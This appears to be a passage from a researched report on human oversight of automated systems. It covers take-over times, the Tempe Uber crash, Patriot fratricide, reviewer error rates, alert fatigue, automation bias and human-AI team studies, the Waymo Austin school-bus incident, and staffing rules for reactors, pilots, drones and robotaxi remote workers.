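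Licensed crews are scarce, so studies of them are small and can easily miss a real effect. The prediction also mainly concerns unexpected automation failures. But a result from students doing a simplified task may not apply to a crew whose members check one another and have practised handling failures for years. A remote worker working alone who sees an unfamiliar street for a few seconds is probably more like the students, so a robotaxi company should take the trade-off seriously even if nuclear plants can avoid it.

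### How long does taking over take?

The largest collection of evidence on how quickly supervisors act comes from drivers resuming control of an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Take-over time runs from a request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering, so it includes noticing, understanding and deciding. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

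Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2025) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found average take-over times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People seem to use much of the time they get. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average take-over times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Take-over time therefore depends partly on how much time the driver is given, so a company cannot treat 2.72 seconds as a fixed human limit.

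Designing for the average take-over time would also leave many drivers without enough time. Take-over times are skewed by a few very slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. If the times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in twenty would need more than 5.3 seconds and one in a hundred more than 7.4. With 5 seconds available, the average driver would have 2.3 seconds to spare, but about one driver in fifteen would still be too late. Martens and Zhang (2020) also attribute collisions to the slow outliers in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same research.

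Almost all these studies used driving simulators. Liang and colleagues also report 1,143 real take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers. The mean take-over time was 1.14 seconds, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably testers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a passenger who is reading could take over.

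A driver can respond quickly without regaining good control. The studies usually count any turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees, or press of the brake pedal by more than 10 percent, as a response, so a panicked jerk of the wheel counts as much as a careful correction. When time is short, drivers tend to respond quickly but overreact. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control.

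A warning ten seconds ahead would give most drivers enough time to respond, but might not be enough for them to steer steadily. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may see nothing wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a trained operator behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a lit road at night, and the woman was crossing with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk.

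| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects an emergency and begins to withhold braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
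| 1 | Is still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Releases control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

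The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and respond soon enough to prevent the crash. That is probably enough for someone already watching the road, but it is close to the average times in the take-over experiments, so even an attentive operator could have failed.

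Uber's design made the operator's task harder. The software withheld braking for one second, partly to check for a false alarm and partly to let the operator take over, but it did not tell her that the second had begun. On the lognormal curve used earlier, only about 3 percent of drivers would respond within one second, even if alerted at its start. An operator who was already watching the woman might have responded in time, but would also have had reason to brake sooner. The operator had the authority to intervene throughout, but that authority was of almost no use to anyone relying on the car to reveal the danger.

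Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have been a faster safeguard, but Uber had disabled it because the two companies' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Without driver input, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a separate track test the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

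The operator's working conditions made her inattention more likely. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people tend to stop checking a machine that almost always works. NTSB calls this automation complacency and notes that people also become worse at detecting failures when they are rare. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings. NTSB still named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors.

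### Patriot in Iraq

The operator in Tempe did not notice the danger. In Iraq in 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries were watching their displays, but the displays were wrong. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) reported that Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how crews shared control with the system. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire unless the crew approves, while in automatic mode the crew can only stop it from firing. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they arrive too fast for people to take part in every step.

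Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to fire on such a missile in self-defence. To veto the engagement, the crew had to discover in very little time that the classification was wrong. The Army had taught crews to trust the system without question, and their training emphasised drills over judgement.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic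 missile, but the Patriot missile's seeker locked onto the F/A-18.

The standby setting was meant to require human approval, and the officer gave it. But he thought he was approving preparation when he was in effect approving an attack, and the control did not make that consequence clear. He may not have known the batteries' mode, or may have forgotten it under pressure. He needed to understand the state of his own weapons as well as the situation in the air.

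An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. The Army had long required "positive human control" over such weapons but never clearly defined it, and in his experience having someone at the control station could be enough to meet the requirement. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

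The general who requested the later Army review complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Ding (2024) puts more weight on software development, tracing the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors. Better training could have helped a crew question a false track, but it would not have stopped the software from producing one. Both explanations concern only the failures. SpaceNews reported that a Defense Science Board task force called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success", so switching off the automation would also have had a downside.

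After the second shootdown, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This gave someone outside the battery a chance to check each target, but a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the authorisation did. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

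## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong decision or stop a sound one. Signal detection theory counts these two mistakes separately. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets one wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors will probably stop the wrong one. If the same reviewer also stops 5 percent of sound decisions, that adds about 50 needless stops, and fewer than 2 percent of all the stops are right.

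The theory also separates a reviewer's ability from their threshold, which is how suspicious a case must look before they stop it. Raising the threshold reduces needless stops but lets more errors through, without changing how well the reviewer can tell sound decisions from wrong ones. The table shows this for the reviewer in the example, using the theory's standard assumption that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for sound and wrong decisions. The costs are based on the earlier figures of $10,000 for a wrong decision and $150 for a stop, and leave out the reviewer's time.

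| Sound decisions stopped | Errors caught | Stops per 1,000 decisions | Stops that are right | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 51 | 1.6% | $9,600 |
| 1% | 56% | 11 | 5.3% | $5,900 |
| 0.1% | 27% | 1.3 | 21% | $7,500 |

Approving everything would cost $10,000. The middle row is close to the best this reviewer can do at these costs, so even a sensible reviewer lets through more than 40% of errors. At the earlier $6 per case, labour and waiting would add $6,000, making the review more expensive than approving everything. If the machine made ten errors in 1,000 decisions instead of one, the review would easily pay for itself.

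Experience pushes reviewers towards the bottom row. Someone who checks 100 decisions a day encounters a real error about once every two working weeks, but at the 5 percent false-alarm rate makes five needless stops every day. Each needless stop causes a delay or a complaint, while the reviewer may never learn of a missed error. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 999 times in 1,000. Reviewers have this incentive to approve even if their vigilance never declines, and so do people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one.

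### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software shows how people respond to frequent false alarms. It warns doctors about dangerous doses, allergies and drug combinations, and they can follow or override each warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of warnings.

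Experts who checked the doctors' overrides judged between 29 and 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A high override rate alone therefore does not show whether the doctors were careless or the alerts were useless.

At one large teaching hospital, most of the drug-interaction alerts that doctors overrode were unnecessary. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, of which doctors overrode 88.2 percent. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. Half the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of anticoagulant, so refining one rule could have prevented many of them. But if the reviewed overrides were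 typical, about 1,100 of the roughly 34,000 overrides called for a change.

Alert fatigue puts those cases at risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how doctors can come to override alerts automatically, including those that could prevent harm. Of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, five examined patient outcomes, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

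### Automation bias

Reviewers can also trust a machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

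The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 30 percent of the later ones were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how strongly advice can sway experts, but not how often a real product misleads experts.

Some other studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Under time pressure, this was no more frequent, but the resulting mistakes were larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent.

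However, the 0.6 percent mostly reflects the model's accuracy, since its displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 observations. In 12 of those, pathologists met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2 percent of all observations, but an operator who wants to know whether reviewers catch errors needs the rate among the 120 wrong predictions, which is 10 percent.

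Officials who review algorithmic advice sometimes accept it when it is wrong and sometimes override it when they should not. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Several studies found that they detained more people as a result and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

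In a more encouraging case that Green mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. They may have done better because they heard details of each family's situation that the tool did not use. An officer comparing two photographs has little information beyond what the software has already processed.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

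An operator deciding whether to keep a reviewer has to compare the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured all three. People did better with AI than without it. But the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23).

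When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

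These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence does not suggest that this was the start of an improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

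AI agents carried out almost all of that analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 171 comparisons are also a small part of the 1,955 in the analysis. Still, the result has the same sign as the earlier one and comes from almost entirely different studies.

Recent medical trials fit the pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75 percent, and those using a customised GPT-4 scored 82 or 85 percent, depending on whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 87 percent, though its lead over the assisted doctors could have been due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists other randomised trials in which doctors assisted by a language model did not clearly outperform the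 model alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on dermatology questions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

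These results support the earlier point that consulting a person can make decisions worse once the software is more accurate than the person. But a reviewer who spoils a few routine decisions and prevents a fatal one may still be worth keeping. The experiments do not measure this, because they generally count every mistake equally and use machines that err far more often than once in 1,000 decisions.

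Most of these experiments also had the person repeat the machine's whole job. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory, and other features of those experiments may explain the result. Still, it supports asking a remote worker for a fact the car lacks rather than for a second opinion on everything the car has detected.

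### The Austin school bus

A wrong answer can also undo a safe choice that the machine has already made. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

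Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The preliminary report does not explain why the worker answered "No". It does not describe the pictures on the worker's screen, how long the worker looked at them, or how many other requests were waiting. The worker may have misread a clear picture, or may have been unable to see the lights and stop arms. Other vehicles driving past may also have made the bus look inactive. The report also does not explain why the car's software accepted the answer, or give the probability the software assigned to the signals being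 active.

The NTSB is investigating this incident and others in Austin and has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened and warned against guessing its findings. Waymo had already announced a recall in December 2025 to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem, so the worker's answer is unlikely to fully explain the incidents.

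The wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, a far worse result than the slightly longer wait a wrong "Yes" would have caused. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm any "No", or have the car stay put while its own sensors still detect something like a stop arm. According to Koopman, the Austin school district had asked for a preset boundary instead, with Waymo suspending service during the hours when school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

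### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. One is causal power, the ability to change the relevant outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no such power. The worker in Michigan had it because the car acted on the answer.

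They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do. The Patriot officer who ordered his launchers to ready status did not understand that he was in effect ordering an attack. In the Austin case, nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the worker had enough information.

Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or monotony can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. A recruiter who must hire the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings may have conflicting aims, and so may a remote worker whose employer rewards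 fast answers.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. Someone who lacks one of them is therefore both a poor safeguard and a poor candidate for blame, which connects their account to Elish's moral crumple zone. People in that position may sense this. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less informed, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one.

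Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. A company could plausibly claim that its reviewers meet all four conditions even if they miss half the errors. The conditions help an operator work out why a review is failing, but the operator still has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Assessing the remedies

One remedy is to have the person judge before seeing the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues reason that a displayed answer draws attention to whatever supports it. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored 82 percent and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

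The trial was an imperfect test of independent judgement because doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the chatbot. The researchers saw signs that its supposedly independent analysis drifted towards what the doctors had written. The trial gives no reason to insist that reviewers judge first if an operator wants the best average score. But separate answers are more useful for finding out when the machine is wrong, because each disagreement marks a case to examine.

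Operators can also insert known errors into the work to keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. Airport security systems do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose an operator adds 20 test errors to the 1,000 decisions in the first example. The reviewer catches 16 of them, and about a quarter of all stops are now right instead of fewer than 2 percent. Suspicion pays off more often, and the operator learns that the catch rate is around 80 percent. (With only 20 tests, the true rate could easily be 60 or 90 percent.)

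Test errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. The software must also stop any test error that reviewers miss from taking effect. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at spotting them later. That makes test errors promising but does not show that they improve reviews during live work.

Showing evidence with a recommendation has mixed results. In the dermatology study, doctors who had been wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 77 percent of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34 percent of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, and in 23 of 25 if none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so harder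 questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a source that appears to support a wrong answer could plausibly mislead a careful reader.

Explanations can fail in the same way. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, although their 2026 analysis associates explanations with larger gains over people working alone. Evidence is most useful when the reviewer can check it independently of the machine's conclusion, as a remote worker can with live video.

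The arithmetic is clearest for giving reviewers fewer but better-chosen cases. If a filter selects 1,000 cases with ten errors among them, the original reviewer makes about 57 stops, of which 14 percent are right. Evidence from medicine supports this approach. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied clinics that screened out unimportant drug-interaction alerts, and doctors there accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 that remained. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75 percent, and doctors accepted more of those that remained.

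Neither case had a randomised comparison group, and higher acceptance does not prove that patients were safer. Filtering also leaves some errors unreviewed, so the operator still needs to spot-check what was filtered out.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, mainly laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person can override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the managers who chose the algorithms to the employees who use them.

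One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, at sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentencing, it has to influence judges, and then their discretion offers little protection against its errors.

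He does not want to let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials distrust an algorithm so much that they expect people to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

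Sterz and colleagues read the research more favourably. They cite studies in which operators did identify automated systems' errors, and progress in designing systems that make this easier. Later results give them some support: when CORA was wrong and the doctors had been right, the doctors kept their answer 65 percent of the time. Human review is therefore far from reliable, but it is still useful, because without it these errors would all go uncorrected.

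This reply weakens Green's demand for evidence less than it weakens his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. A reviewer who catches 65 percent of errors may justify using a system whose errors are rare and reversible, but not one that often sends the wrong person to jail. An agency can't tell which situation it is in until it measures the catch rate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly ask anyone who advertises a "human in the loop" to say what effect the person has and what evidence supports the claim. For robotaxis, a useful answer would include how often remote workers correct a car's mistake and how often they introduce one, as happened in Austin.

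## How are supervision teams staffed, trained and run?

American nuclear regulators already require the kind of evidence that Green wants from public agencies. A company that wants to run a plant with a smaller control-room crew than the rules require must first show in a simulator that the crew can handle several problems at once. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no federal standards govern remote assistance for robotaxis, so robotaxi companies choose their own staffing levels.

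### Three operators for twelve reactors

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule sets minimum crew sizes by the number of reactors. One operating reactor needs two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two ordinary operators. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, notes that a footnote to the rule suggests two senior and four ordinary operators for three reactors with a shared control room. The rule also requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor.

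This was a problem for NuScale Power, an American company that had designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors and a single control room. Twelve 50-megawatt reactors would have needed 12 people at the controls but produced less power than one conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor, which can run with four licensed operators.

The NRC can grant an exemption if the applicant shows that the public would be about as safe as under the rule. The applicant has to justify the crew in several steps:

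1. It lists the tasks that the design leaves to people, and the displays and controls each task requires.
2. It estimates how long each task takes, how much time is available and how much workload it adds.
3. It assigns the tasks to posts and looks for the plant conditions that would put those posts under most strain.
4. It runs trained crews through those conditions in a realistic simulator, and measures their performance, workload and situation awareness.

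NuScale first proposed a crew of six operators. In August 2016, two crews each completed three scenarios over two weeks, and the NRC audited one of those weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The company later tried a crew of three, two senior operators and one ordinary operator. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of these trials. Two crews took part after 30 hours of simulator training, which had covered only 3 of the 20 events in the new scenarios.

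NuScale designed one scenario to cause stress by making it impossible for the crew to prevent damage to a reactor core. In another, the crew had to handle a serious event on one reactor while dealing with events on a second. In the last, a single event affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them down manually. Some of the automation also failed.

The crews completed every time-limited task on time. The only unfinished task was an administrative one that a crew put aside to deal with a reactor. Average workload ranged from 10 to 28 out of 100, depending on the post, and the highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration. Situation awareness scores averaged 97 percent.

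These six runs alone would not have justified the crew. A crew that failed in a third of such emergencies would still get through six in a row about 9 percent of the time. The scenarios were also busy, so they did not test whether three people stay alert through a quiet night. All three operators were in the control room throughout, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site.

NuScale's case depended more on the reactors. The design requires no operator action in any accident it must by law withstand, and the advisory committee noted that the plant could go 72 hours without intervention in such accidents. In rarer accidents, only two human actions matter, and one person can carry out either from the control room. The NRC approved the crew of three on condition that this remains true. NuScale was already planning more powerful reactors, and if those require more operator action,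 the company will have to justify the crew again.

The crew of three also has no shift technical advisor, an engineer who advises the crew independently. The NRC introduced this post after the Three Mile Island accident. NuScale reviewed the advisor's 32 tasks, found that most duplicated the supervisor's, and gave the rest to other members of the crew. A task list may undervalue the advisor, because someone who is not operating the plant can notice a mistake that the operators are too busy to see. The advisory committee accepted the change but recommended adding independent engineering expertise while the first plant starts up and gains experience.

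### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for two to two and a half hours. Researchers at the Dutch and German aerospace centres studied the idea for EASA, using interviews, a survey and experiments in Airbus simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls.

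EASA reached the same conclusion in June 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. The finding does not prove that the flights would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so some of the gaps may be easier to close than they appear in the report.

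One gap is detecting when a pilot flying alone collapses or becomes confused. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are less accurate than a colleague, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software could check for illogical commands, but a pilot may enter no commands for long stretches of a cruise. A cabin crew member could check on the pilot regularly, but would probably notice a problem later than someone in the next seat.

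The sleeping pilot also cannot help at once, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a condition called sleep inertia. In the experiments, a pilot who had just woken was not supposed to act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this rule hard to follow. The experiments did not find that sleep inertia made crews perform worse, but few pilots took part, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

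Pilots normally check each other's work, and no known system can do this for every decision. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

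NuScale could remove people from its control room because it showed that very little depended on them in an accident. The aviation researchers identified what the second pilot does but found no adequate replacement for several of those functions. A robotaxi company that wants fewer remote workers could similarly list what its workers do in a blackout or at a fire and show what will do those tasks instead.

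### Drone operators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed requiring companies that fly drones beyond their pilot's sight to fill certain roles. The agency published the proposal, called Part 108, in August 2025 and reopened it for comment in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. A draft of the final rule went to the White House for review in July 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

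Under the proposal, each company appoints an operations supervisor, who has final authority over the safe operation of all its drones. Supervisors can qualify through training, experience or expertise, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The supervisor must also make sure the company trains its staff adequately, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). A flight coordinator monitors flights as they happen and intervenes when necessary. AirData, which sells services to drone operators, says one coordinator can oversee several aircraft.

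However, a company needs a flight coordinator only if the drone manufacturer's instructions call for one, according to a guide from SkyTrade. Without a coordinator, the supervisor would be answerable for flights that nobody is watching. This could be reasonable for a light drone over empty farmland. But manufacturers have a commercial reason to write instructions that require fewer staff, so safety depends on how well the FAA checks those instructions.

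### Robotaxi workers and California's rules

Waymo divides its remote staff between assistance agents, who respond to requests from the cars, and an event response team, which deals with collisions and the police. This makes sense because it lets each group specialize and keeps long calls from delaying routine requests. In the 20 minutes an agent might spend on the phone to the police, they could answer 40 routine requests of 30 seconds each.

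Half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are overseas, and the company has told the Senate that some are in the Philippines. The overseas workers need a local driving licence but not an American one. The other six companies that Senator Markey's office questioned use no overseas workers and require an American licence, though Motional exempts a few people whose disability prevents them from getting one.

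The senator's office argues that people who influence cars on American roads should have passed an American driving test. A driver from a country without American school buses may not know what their stop arms mean. But the worker who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain that error. A licence also proves only that someone once passed a general driving test. A company would learn more by testing its workers on pictures of school buses, police signals and roadworks from the cities they serve.

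Remote driving, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour, requires a different skill. At that speed a car travels only 1.3 metres during a network delay of 300 milliseconds, but the remote driver still has to judge distances on a screen and steer around people. Certification to answer questions about traffic cones would be little evidence that someone can do this.

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that give robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer a call from the emergency services and two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that officials have closed electronically. During the San Francisco blackout, one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold.

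California's governor signed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Companies will need "local incident technicians" who can attend in person, and will have to notify local governments when a failure affects their whole system. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence. This rule may not affect Waymo's overseas agents, who give advice but do not drive.

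The requirements Legal 500 highlights do not include a minimum number of workers per vehicle. An inspector could easily check a fixed ratio, but a ratio that provides more than enough workers on an ordinary day can provide far too few in a blackout. The law puts more weight on results. Local authorities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

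That penalty is probably too small to change staffing by itself. Keeping one more worker on duty around the clock at, say, $30 an hour costs about $260,000 a year, so the extra worker would have to prevent at least 26 of the largest penalties to cover that cost. Thirty minutes is also a very long time for a fire engine to wait. A company has a much stronger reason to hire if it could lose its permit or be sued after a death.

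### Shifts and handovers

There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing one post at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. Keeping Waymo's 70 or so workers on duty therefore takes a staff of at least 294. A company that hires only that many people has nobody to spare for drills, so drills become the easiest thing to cancel.

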